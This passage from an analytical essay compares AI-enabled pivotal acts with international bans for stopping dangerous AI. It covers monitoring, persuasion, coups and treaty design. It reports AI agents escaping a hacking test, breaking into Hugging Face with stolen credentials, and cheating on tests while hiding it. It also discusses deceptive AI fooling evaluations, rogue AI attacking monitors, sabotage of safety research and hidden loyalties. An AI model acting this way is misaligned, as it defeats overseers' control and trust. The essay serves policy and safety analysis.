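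A single failure could also matter more under a ban on superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can be a success even though North Korea built nuclear weapons, but this ban would have failed with one such exception if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

### Why hasn't the world banned gain-of-function research?

Critch hoped that demonstrations of AI's abilities would persuade outsiders to regulate it. In a 2022 comment replying to him, the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that governments would ban AI, since frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research had not led to a ban. He thought AI would be harder still to ban because its central dangers are hard to notice.

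In 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers in the field voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each proposal.

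Wentworth's argument works only if a ban on gain-of-function research is easier than a ban on dangerous AI development in every way that matters. One reply was that gain-of-function research threatens individuals much more than it threatens governments. States want to keep their power, so a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government might frighten officials in a way that a dangerous virus does not. This is a good reply, but it depends on a demonstration that nobody has yet given.

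Another participant wondered how hard anyone had tried to get a ban. As he remembered it, leading biosecurity experts had not concentrated on one because they saw easier ways to reduce the danger. If that is right, the lack of a ban is weaker evidence about what governments can do. He suggested campaigning for one partly as practice for AI, though he admitted that well-informed people disagreed about whether this was feasible or useful.

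Critch conceded more than the others. He told Yudkowsky, who had made the same comparison, that as a detached observer he might bet the same way. But he didn't think it was productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate.

About a year later Wentworth softened his prediction slightly, because governments had moved a little closer to a ban on AI. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 and the talks between the United States and China are further small steps in that direction. Trump's opposition to global rules, however, supports Wentworth's original view.

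His comparison has also weakened, because governments have since done more to restrict gain-of-function research. Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens in 2023. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new oversight policy. Officials missed the September deadline for that policy. The order controls federal money, so it does not directly forbid privately funded work. No treaty bans such research worldwide.

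This is more than Wentworth expected in 2022, but it came 14 years after the ferret experiments and after a pandemic that many American politicians blame on a laboratory in Wuhan. It was also one government restricting its own spending, without any agreement with China. A comparable response to AI would come only after a disaster that people had survived, and would leave rival states free to continue developing it.

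## Can AI make law and diplomacy work better?

Governments might restrict dangerous AI sooner, and with more confidence in each other, if AI helped them see the danger, check for violations and agree on terms. People in existing institutions would still pass the laws and sign the treaties.

### Pivotal processes and "AI for AI safety"

Critch's main example of a pivotal process is an "AI immune system". In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines that the internet becomes much more secure, and that a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. The same network could result from a pivotal act, if one institution imposed it on the world, or from a pivotal process, if companies designed the emitters and various states installed them on their own territory.

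Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter thought the emitters would need explosive warheads, so a false alarm would mean launching a missile, perhaps into China or Russia. Critch offered the network only as a simplified example, but Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse applies to any process meant to cover the whole world.

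The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader proposal in *AI for AI safety* (March 2025). He wants people to use AI to get better at making stronger AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back its development. He describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next generation safe. The second loop has to keep up with the first or slow it down. Like Critch, Carlsmith thinks many small contributions could together achieve what others expect from a single act.

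A commenter objected that Carlsmith's simple model follows one developer, while humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith answered that he had discussed the other developers elsewhere and left them out for simplicity. The objection still matters when choosing among uses of AI, because better safety research at one company won't stop a reckless competitor, but better monitoring or negotiation might.

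### Showing outsiders the danger

An accident in 2026 gave Critch's hope that demonstrations would lead to regulation its best test so far.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They apparently did this to get information that would help them complete the test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

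Two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

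Nate Soares called the incident a warning shot and said that stopping AI from getting smarter would probably require global collaboration. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that OpenAI needed to raise money and that its investors take stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful.

Politicians responded within days. The House "kill switch" bill appeared on July 23 (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and calling for hearings (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence (ABC News 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*). Companies then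 signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise about hacking (The Straits Times 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

| Action | What ties it to the incident | What else may have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill, July 23 | Its sponsors unveiled it the week OpenAI disclosed the attack | They had probably begun drafting it earlier |
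| Hawley's investigation, September 10 | His letter to OpenAI is about the attack | An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety two days before |
| Sanders's bill, announced the same week | He said AI was escaping its developers' control | The same resignation |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Companies promised to work to stop their AI from hacking systems "in unintended ways" | Similar incidents at Anthropic, anger about data centres, and elections five weeks away |

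The incident clearly caused Hawley's investigation, and it very likely explains the Accord's wording on hacking. It is much harder to say whether there would have been an Accord without it. Trump had already ordered a system for testing new models in June, before the public knew about the attack. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, but a single poll can't show how many of them the incident had persuaded.

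The Accord that followed the incident is only voluntary, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). At the Senate hearing, two senators who took the danger seriously disagreed about what China would do. Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a pause because she thought China wouldn't join one. Ruben Gallego doubted this, since a government that tightly controls the internet seems unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely.

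Outsiders also depend on developers to report such incidents. In October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

Researchers could avoid some of this dependence by staging demonstrations. Carlsmith suggests using AI to help make "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait so they can study it. Demonstrating danger with these models would be safer than waiting for accidents, but sceptics could more easily dismiss the results as staged. Sceptics dismissed even a real attack partly because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. A demonstration would be more convincing if an independent group chose the test in advance and promised to publish the result even if the model behaved well.

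### Watching for violations

AI can read far more records than human inspectors can. Anthropic has already relied on Claude to search its transcripts for serious incidents. Treaty inspectors could similarly use AI to examine code, power use and network traffic from declared data centres.

The usefulness of AI monitoring depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 training runs a year, five of which break the rules. An AI monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful runs would raise about 105 alarms, about five of them real. If inspectors follow up each alarm, this is excellent, because they have 105 runs to check instead of 10,000. If each alarm set off one of Critch's emitters, the network would destroy about 100 lawful projects a year.

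Rivals would also have to trust the monitor. The United States and China might each suspect that a monitor built by the other had learned to ignore its builder's violations. Each country could run its own monitor on the same data and demand an inspection whenever either monitor raised an alarm. If the two monitors made mistakes independently, only 0.25% of violations would get past both, but the pair would raise about 200 false alarms a year. Neither monitor can analyse a data centre that its owner has hidden.

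A rogue AI might also attack the monitor. One commenter on Critch's essay explained that engineers can make a machine practically impossible to hack by making its program unchangeable and giving it almost no contact with the outside. Another doubted that this would work for a rogue-AI detector, which must take in data from untrusted machines and needs frequent updates. It would therefore be safer to keep people between the detector and anything that can shut computers down.

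Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, raised a further problem at the Senate hearing. In 2025, researchers had already found that an OpenAI model's written reasoning was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand it. Hobbhahn said someone could train another AI to interpret the reasoning, but that this seemed like "a very brittle solution".

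### Finding terms that both sides accept

Carlsmith thinks AIs could negotiate, find deals that benefit both sides, and design ways to make promises credible. The best evidence that AI can help people agree comes from small groups of ordinary citizens.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants in each group wrote their opinions on a divisive political question. The AI drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, then revised them in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

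That is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were not professionals. Participants also had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement, whereas a government that signs a treaty may give up something it badly wants.

A mediator could still help with disputes like the one over nuclear test inspections in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Suppose the Soviets would secretly have accepted five and the Americans would have settled for four. If both had told a trusted AI their limits, it could have announced that a deal was possible without revealing anything else. But the Soviets might have claimed that four was their maximum, hoping for fewer inspections, while the Americans claimed to need at least five, and the AI would then have found no deal.

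Even a smarter mediator can't guarantee agreement whenever a deal would benefit both sides. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to them, and a worthwhile trade may or may not exist, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. AI might do more good by suggesting different terms. In the nuclear test ban talks, the Soviets feared spies and the Americans feared secret tests, so sealed instruments might have suited both better than a compromise on inspection visits. But no mediator could find acceptable terms if one government was sure that it would win the AI race and control the result.

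### Speeding up safety research

Carlsmith considers research on alignment the most important use of AI for safety. The danger is that AI will speed up other research more.

Suppose it takes 12 months to make AI one step more capable, and 12 months of parallel work to learn how to make that step safe. If AI makes the capability research five times as fast but only doubles the speed of the safety research, the capability research takes 2.4 months and the safety research takes six. Developers then have to wait 3.6 months at every step or go ahead without knowing how to make it safe. If people had to do a quarter of the safety work themselves, the safety research would take at least three months, however fast the AI was. AI research assistants can therefore shorten the time developers need to hold back, but developers would still need to hold back.

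Carlsmith gives three main reasons why the plan might fail. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A power-seeking AI may sabotage safety research in particular. And an AI capable enough to help may be capable enough to take over. The OpenAI agents make the first worry more concrete, because a research assistant that cheats and hides it could produce convincing but wrong results. Leahy and colleagues, whose 2024 critique Carlsmith quotes, object to the whole plan because they think people have to solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI to help.

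Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can help enormously but can't yet overpower humanity. A pause at that point would achieve more per month than an earlier one, because the AIs could do safety research during it. But he admits that people have good reason to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last moment. An early pause might also make later ones easier, since governments would have had practice.

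### When does help become coercion?

An AI could also help by persuading officials to act. However, a plan isn't political in the sense used here just because it goes through a legislature. Critch counts it as a pivotal act if a developer uses AGI to run a mass media campaign that gets competitors closed by law. If an AI persuades a government so effectively that the government can't refuse, the developer has imposed its will as surely as if it had disabled the government's computers.

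Current AI is far from that, but it can change people's minds:

- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.
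- Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AIs argue for candidates in real elections. Among 2,306 Americans, talking to a pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points.
- Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had an AI argue with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Nearly all of the AI's claims that a fact-checker examined were true.

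The last result shows that an AI can persuade people without deceiving them. All three studies measured the opinions of individuals who had little reason to resist. Ministers have advisers and opponents, as well as careers to protect, so the effects on a government could be much smaller.

Disclosure is one test of whether persuasion has become coercion. Officials should know when they are dealing with an AI, who controls it and what that person wants. Disclosure is necessary but doesn't protect them much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written policy arguments to about 1,600 Americans. The arguments moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference.

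Officials must also be able to refuse. A threat fails this test, because a government that refuses ends up worse off than if nobody had approached it. Irresistible persuasion fails too, but is harder to recognise. One way to detect it would be to have the AI argue for a ban to one group of officials and against the same ban to a similar group. If it persuaded nearly everyone in both groups, the outcome would depend on its skill and hardly at all on the merits of the ban.

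Opponents should also have access to equally good tools. Imagine a 100-member legislature where 45 members support a bill, and an AI with a 10% chance of changing the mind of anyone it talks to. If only the supporters have the AI and use it on the 55 opponents, they have about a 48% chance of reaching a majority of 51. If the opponents also use an equally good AI on the 45 supporters, that chance falls to about 7%. A developer that keeps its best model secret would not meet this condition, even if it told officials everything else.

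METR's part in the events of 2026 passes all three tests. Its investigators published their findings, OpenAI could respond, and senators who heard the evidence remained free to disagree about what to do.

### Would an AI weak enough to be safe add much?

Yudkowsky's view that no weak pivotal act exists suggests that AI could not improve law and diplomacy enough to prevent dangerous AI development. He gave the example of using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thought this might improve public debate but wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

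An AI that helps institutions doesn't have to stop the laboratory itself. Governments already have police, courts and armies, and may lack only good information or confidence in each other. Carlsmith suggests that AI may become useful for coordination before it becomes useful for alignment research, so the safer uses could come first. Small improvements can matter a great deal when a decision is near a threshold. In the game between two states described above, a state that thinks the winner of a race has a 50% chance of losing control will stop only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too. A monitor that raised each state's confidence from 45% to 55% could therefore lead both to stop, even if it couldn't overpower anyone.

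AI can help much less when a government has the information and still doesn't want to act. Leaders who think the chance of losing control is below 30% won't stop in that game, however confident they are in the other side. Better evidence might raise their estimate, but it also might not persuade them. An AI that could overcome their reluctance regardless of the evidence would no longer be weak, and using it that way would fail the test of whether they could refuse.

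## Who would hold power if either approach succeeded?

Any system powerful enough to stop every dangerous AI project could probably be used for other purposes too. A developer whose AI disabled its rivals' computers would still have that AI afterwards. Enforcing a ban would give states inspectors, records and a right to enter other people's data centres, possibly for decades.

### What the winner could do next

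Many proposed pivotal acts require a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power for one actor to impose its will on all others. Supporters of these acts imagine a developer using that power for something limited, such as keeping powerful computers out of people's hands. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that the same power would let the developer "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". He thinks existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival.

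The developer's good intentions wouldn't remove this threat. Other governments can't observe intentions, and the people in charge of the AI could change their minds or lose control of it to someone worse. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can confine such an AI to one task, only the developer's self-restraint would keep the act limited. One commenter doubted that anyone with that much power would stop after the one act.

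### Soares's answer

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares often hears the complaint that a few people should not control everyone's future. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it, and he doubts that a committee would do it well. But he thinks it would be wrong for whoever does it to decide what the future should be like.

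He would therefore have the group do only two things: end the danger that somebody destroys the world with AGI, then hand the larger questions to a process that lets humanity keep learning and changing its moral views. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals forever. He argues that people today would do the same harm by fixing theirs, so the group should try not to impose its own values on the future.

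Soares is fairly confident that the handover would go well. Once nobody could destroy the world at short notice, people could take as long as they liked to choose the process. Alignment researchers have already thought about how to do it. He also expects that anyone careful enough to align a powerful AI would probably be careful enough to see the danger of ruling with it.

The point about time is convincing if the danger has ended. The point about character is weaker, because being skilled at alignment doesn't make someone willing to give up power. The researchers who aligned the AI might not even control it, since a chief executive or a president could take it from them. Whoever did control it would have to give up power when nobody could make them, and would decide for themselves when the danger was over. If stopping new projects took decades of enforcement, they might not have to make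 that decision for a long time.

A reader who shared Soares's aim also argued that a future in which people are left completely free could include torture, but that forbidding torture forever would itself shape the future. The group would therefore have to make at least some lasting moral choices for everyone else.

### What a lasting ban would have to watch

Critch hoped to avoid a single ruler by having many states and companies build his "AI immune system", the network of emitters that would shut down rogue AI. In his reply under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky assumed that a global dictatorship would have to run the network. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused to let it monitor their computers, whether it would send drones to kill leaders who opposed it, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its own citizens.

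If each state controlled the emitters on its own territory, there would be no need for a dictatorship. But a rogue AI in a country without emitters would be safe from the network, so the other states would have to accept that gap or attack across the border.

Whoever updated the network's detection software would also have a lot of power. Officials could misuse the updates, for instance by programming the network to treat an opposition party's servers as a threat.

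The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If one person could use such a technology to kill millions, the police would have to stop every would-be attacker before they acted. If it gave states a reason to attack each other, something would have to restrain every state. Bostrom concluded that extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance would together protect against most such technologies.

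He illustrated the policing with a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculated that if the system cost $140 per person each year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

Bostrom did not say that anyone should build this. According to a comment under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, critics often misread him as claiming that mass surveillance is necessary, when he claimed this only for technologies such as a weapon that would let one person kill billions. He warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He also accepted that, in theory, a single superpower could impose the necessary governance on everyone else.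 His argument therefore supports a pivotal act by a state as much as it supports a treaty.

How much surveillance a ban on dangerous AI would need depends on how many people could build one. As long as building one takes thousands of chips, inspectors can monitor data centres and not people's homes. But the MIRI draft leaves up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years.

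Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main reasons for also banning research. If the ban slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year, it would take about 15 years before a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. Governments could then leave most computer owners alone, but would have to monitor researchers.

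Critics doubt that a ban would stay this narrow. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project doubts that a pause could work, but says an effective one would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

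The 2023 essay on regulation expressed much less worry. It predicted that people would keep their democracies and their freedom of expression, while some companies and researchers would lose the right to do certain things. The commenter it was answering replied that democracies divide power because they don't trust officials to use it unselfishly, and couldn't imagine an institution able to prevent dangerous AI indefinitely but unable to silence dissidents.

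For the first few years of a ban, the essay's argument is stronger, because inspecting data centres is much more like inspecting nuclear plants than like making everyone wear a camera. The commenter's worry becomes more serious the longer the ban lasts and the less compute a violation takes.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips in a few places and tracks researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison matters only if somebody can align a superintelligence, and they doubt that anyone will soon. If they are right about alignment, the main reason for a ban is to prevent extinction, and its risk of tyranny is simply a drawback.

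### How AI weakens the usual checks

Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this check on their power by replacing the people who might refuse. A ruler might not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

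A small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A leader might replace staff with AIs that obey only that leader. A developer's chief executive might secretly make its AIs loyal to himself, then have them build the same loyalty into their successors, including those the army buys. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. All three would require AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025.

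A successful pivotal act would greatly increase the danger of a coup. Forethought considers the risk much higher when one project is far ahead of the others, and lists sabotage of rivals as a way for the leader to stay ahead. Nobody outside such a project would know enough to check its AIs for hidden loyalties. Even a developer that had acted only to prevent extinction would have created this situation, and would then need to guard against its own executives and any head of state who demanded access.

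An early enough ban would prevent anyone from building the AI that such a coup requires. But AI that already existed could still help a government abuse the ban. According to Forethought, governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them enforce the law selectively against their opponents. For example, a government that used AI to search data centre records for forbidden training runs could also use it to search those records for dissidents.

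The danger of a coup could also return when the ban ended, especially if governments then pooled their work in the global AI project that the MIRI draft suggests. Forethought advises against putting all advanced development into one project unless necessary to reduce other risks. If governments do it anyway, Forethought wants legislatures, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

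### Which safeguards would survive?

| Safeguard | After one developer's AI-enabled act | Under a ban run by several states |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | The developer could require several people to approve the AI's orders, but could later drop the rule | The leading governments can block each other |
| Courts | A judge could rule against the developer but might be unable to enforce it | National courts could restrain their own governments, where they are independent |
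| Expiry date | A promise that nobody could enforce | States could write one into the treaty |
| Inspection by rivals | Only if the developer allowed it | Part of the agreement |
| Stated condition for ending | The developer would judge whether anyone had met it | The member states would judge |

Forethought recommends many safeguards for a developer to adopt before it has such power. The developer could train its AIs to obey the law, let outsiders examine its training data and code, and split the work so that no single team could insert a secret loyalty. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them. The most durable safeguards are those that can't be changed without someone else's consent, such as contract terms that a government can't change unless the company agrees. After a pivotal act, the developer would need few people's consent.

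Dividing authority over the monitoring system could make abuse much less likely. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a government will want to turn the system against its opponents. If it controls the system alone, the chance of such abuse within 30 years is about 45%. If two governments have to agree, and their wishes are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. But the American and Chinese governments might both want to watch their critics, or each might ignore what the other did at home. Their vetoes would therefore protect each state from the other much better than they would protect citizens from their own government.

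### How would a ban end?

A ban that nobody can end gives lasting power to whoever runs it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none that contained conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only have rules for how a single state may leave, which the United States used to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

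A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the ban to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to race.

Making safety the condition for lifting a ban addresses the right question, but it is harder to judge whether that condition has been met. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If the condition had been passing the first test, governments would have lifted the ban too soon.

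People with a stake in the answer would also try to influence it. Companies might build systems that technically met the condition but were still dangerous, while someone who wanted to keep the ban could stage an accident.

Finke recommends a five-year ban, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The member states would have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree in time, they could extend the ban by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement starting to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre.

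Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the ban to end could refuse to extend it, so the plan protects better against a permanent ban. The MIRI draft protects better against a premature end, because the United States or China could keep the ban going.

### Which mistakes could people undo?

| What goes wrong | Could people undo it? | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-enabled act destroys harmless computers | Mostly, within months or years | Owners and chipmakers, if the AI let them |
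| A ban delays useful AI for too long | Yes, but too late for anyone who died waiting for a treatment | The governments that control the ban |
| Officials use the ban's monitoring against opponents | With difficulty | Courts, legislatures and voters, while they still have power |
| Somebody uses AI to seize a country | Perhaps never | Other countries, or people whom the AI had not yet replaced |
| Governments end a ban too early and somebody builds an AI that nobody can control | No | Nobody |

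Forethought thinks that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely, because AI could keep pursuing their goals and they would no longer need even their closest allies. If they took over the country with the best AI, they might eventually control the rest of the world, and then no foreign government could remove them.

Lifting a ban too early could also be irreversible. Peter Barnett of MIRI warns that governments might not notice when they pass the point after which they can no longer restrain AI, so he advises them to be cautious while they still have a choice. A ban that lasts too long is easier to correct, provided the governments running it still answer to people who can tell them to stop.

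## Do the difficulties differ in kind or only in degree?

Two tasks differ only in degree if more of the same effort would be enough to complete the harder one. Translating a 500-page book is harder than translating a pamphlet, but a publisher can hire more translators. Translating a book in a script that nobody can read is a different kind of problem, because extra translators can't help until somebody deciphers the script.

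Using another AI to stop dangerous AI mostly takes technical ability, while stopping it with a ban mostly takes political ability. The difficulties differ in kind if one route has an obstacle that the other lacks and that no amount of the other route's strengths could overcome. If they differ only in degree, people can make up for a shortage of one ability with more of the other, and can choose between the routes by comparing their chances of success. A difference in kind wouldn't show which route is easier, because an obstacle unique to one route may take less work to overcome than a large number of ordinary obstacles on the other.

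People who see a difference in kind could point to five contrasts.

| Question | An AI-enabled act | A ban |
|---|---|---|
| Can people survive a failure and learn from it? | No, a misaligned AI kills everyone | Yes, governments amend the law |
| Does success depend on other people's choices? | No, the AI overpowers them | Yes, states have to agree |
| Does the obstacle adapt? | No, it is an engineering problem | Yes, people look for loopholes |
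| Has anyone done anything similar? | No | Yes, there have been other bans |
| Can people recognise success? | No, a deceptive AI looks like an aligned one | Yes, states sign and comply |

### Failure and learning

A failure is final if it ends in an uncontrolled superintelligence, whether the route there was technical or political. A developer gets only one try with an AI that could overpower everyone, while a government can usually amend a bad law. But this contrast compares the worst technical failure with the mildest political one. If someone secretly breaks a ban and builds an AI that nobody can control, nobody will get to amend the treaty. A technical attempt can also fail mildly, for instance if an AI told to disable chips refuses or misses half of them.

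The routes still differ in how many mild failures people can expect first. Suppose negotiators can make five attempts at a ban, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A developer who gets only one attempt is much worse off if it also has a 10% chance of success, but would be equally well off with a 41% chance, so having several attempts is an advantage of degree.

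In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that a lack of feedback makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late, while researchers can still learn from experiments on weaker models. If he is right, political means may leave less room for error than they seem to, because governments may never experience a small disaster that would teach them to act.

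### Other people's choices

An AI-enabled act can succeed without the agreement of the people it stops, as long as nobody blocks it. Employees can leak the plan, and governments can seize the AI or attack its owners. A ban also involves some coercion, since its members would threaten states that stayed out. Both routes depend on what other people do, but only a ban needs some of them to agree.

Two countries could both fear an uncontrolled AI and still be unable to agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who may inspect military sites. Friedman makes this objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He is responding to *AI 2040* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal would attract China by giving it access to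 algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal kept a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China.

Suppose the United States will sign an agreement only if it keeps a lead of at least four months, and China only if that lead is at most two. No lead satisfies both. Better technology might still help if the United States wants three of its four months as insurance against cheating. Reliable inspections could then reduce its demand to one month, and a lead of one or two months would suit both countries. But if it wants all four months to win the AI race, inspections won't change its demand.

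The need for consent is therefore the best candidate for a difference in kind. A government can refuse for reasons that technical skill doesn't address, unless the skill is great enough to overpower or manipulate the government.

### Opponents who adapt

Both technical and legal means of preventing dangerous AI development may face intelligent opposition. Anyone who enforces a law has to expect people to look for ways around it, and a misaligned AI could hide its goals and plan around its makers' tests. This makes aligning a powerful AI unlike building a bridge, where engineers face no intelligent opponent.

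Opponents of a ban can also change what they are trying to achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that in its scenario, a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would at least slow America down even if the secret project didn't win.

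The larger difference is in the opponents' ability. Human cheats are about as clever as human inspectors, but a misaligned superintelligence would be far cleverer than its makers. Chess ratings show how a difference in degree can start to act like a difference in kind. In the Elo system, a player rated 100 points below an opponent can expect about 36% of the possible score. At 400 points below, this falls to 9%, and at 1,000 points to 0.3%. A little extra preparation won't help much at that gap, even though the rules of the game are the same.

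Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky exaggerates this gap. Yudkowsky readily assumes that future AIs will find some way to cause trouble, but he doesn't assume that future researchers will find some way to stop them. Christiano says that Yudkowsky treats this as a difference in kind when it is one of degree, and smaller than he believes. He adds that people who want to solve alignment already exist, while AIs that work against them will exist only if those people have already failed at a significant part of the job. This answer is good if AI improves gradually, but less reassuring if the first hostile AI is already far more capable than the researchers.

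### Precedents and signs of success

Both the political and the technical route would extend familiar activities far beyond anything people have managed so far, so whether either has a precedent depends on how broadly one describes the task. Governments have banned dangerous technologies before, with mixed results, and have signed treaties to give up weapons and chemicals, but they have never agreed to give up something that most of them expected to make them much richer. Engineers routinely make machines that do what they are supposed to do, and states have sabotaged each other's centrifuges, but nobody has ever used a superintelligence or disabled an entire industry worldwide.

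Christiano accepts that a policy change on this scale would be an unusual success by historical standards. He thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, because society has put so little effort into it. He also thinks MIRI's failures are weak evidence about its difficulty, since MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. A lack of precedents is therefore a reason to be uncertain about any estimate of difficulty, high or low.

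It is hard to tell whether either approach has worked. An aligned AI and a deceptive one might behave identically in every test. A ban that everyone obeys can look just like one that somebody is secretly breaking, as the ban on biological weapons did for nearly two decades while the Soviet Union ran a secret programme. An AI should in principle be easier to check, because its developer has every number inside it and can run it a million times, whereas inspectors can't rerun a rival government to see whether it would cheat under other conditions. But researchers still can't explain what most of an AI's numbers do.

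A ban also eventually requires someone to recognise an aligned AI. MIRI warns that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. Partly for this reason, Soares suggests enhancing human intelligence instead of building AGI, because people could more easily tell whether that had worked. Until someone can recognise an aligned AI, a ban only postpones the problem of detecting a deceptive one, and it also requires detecting governments that lie about complying.

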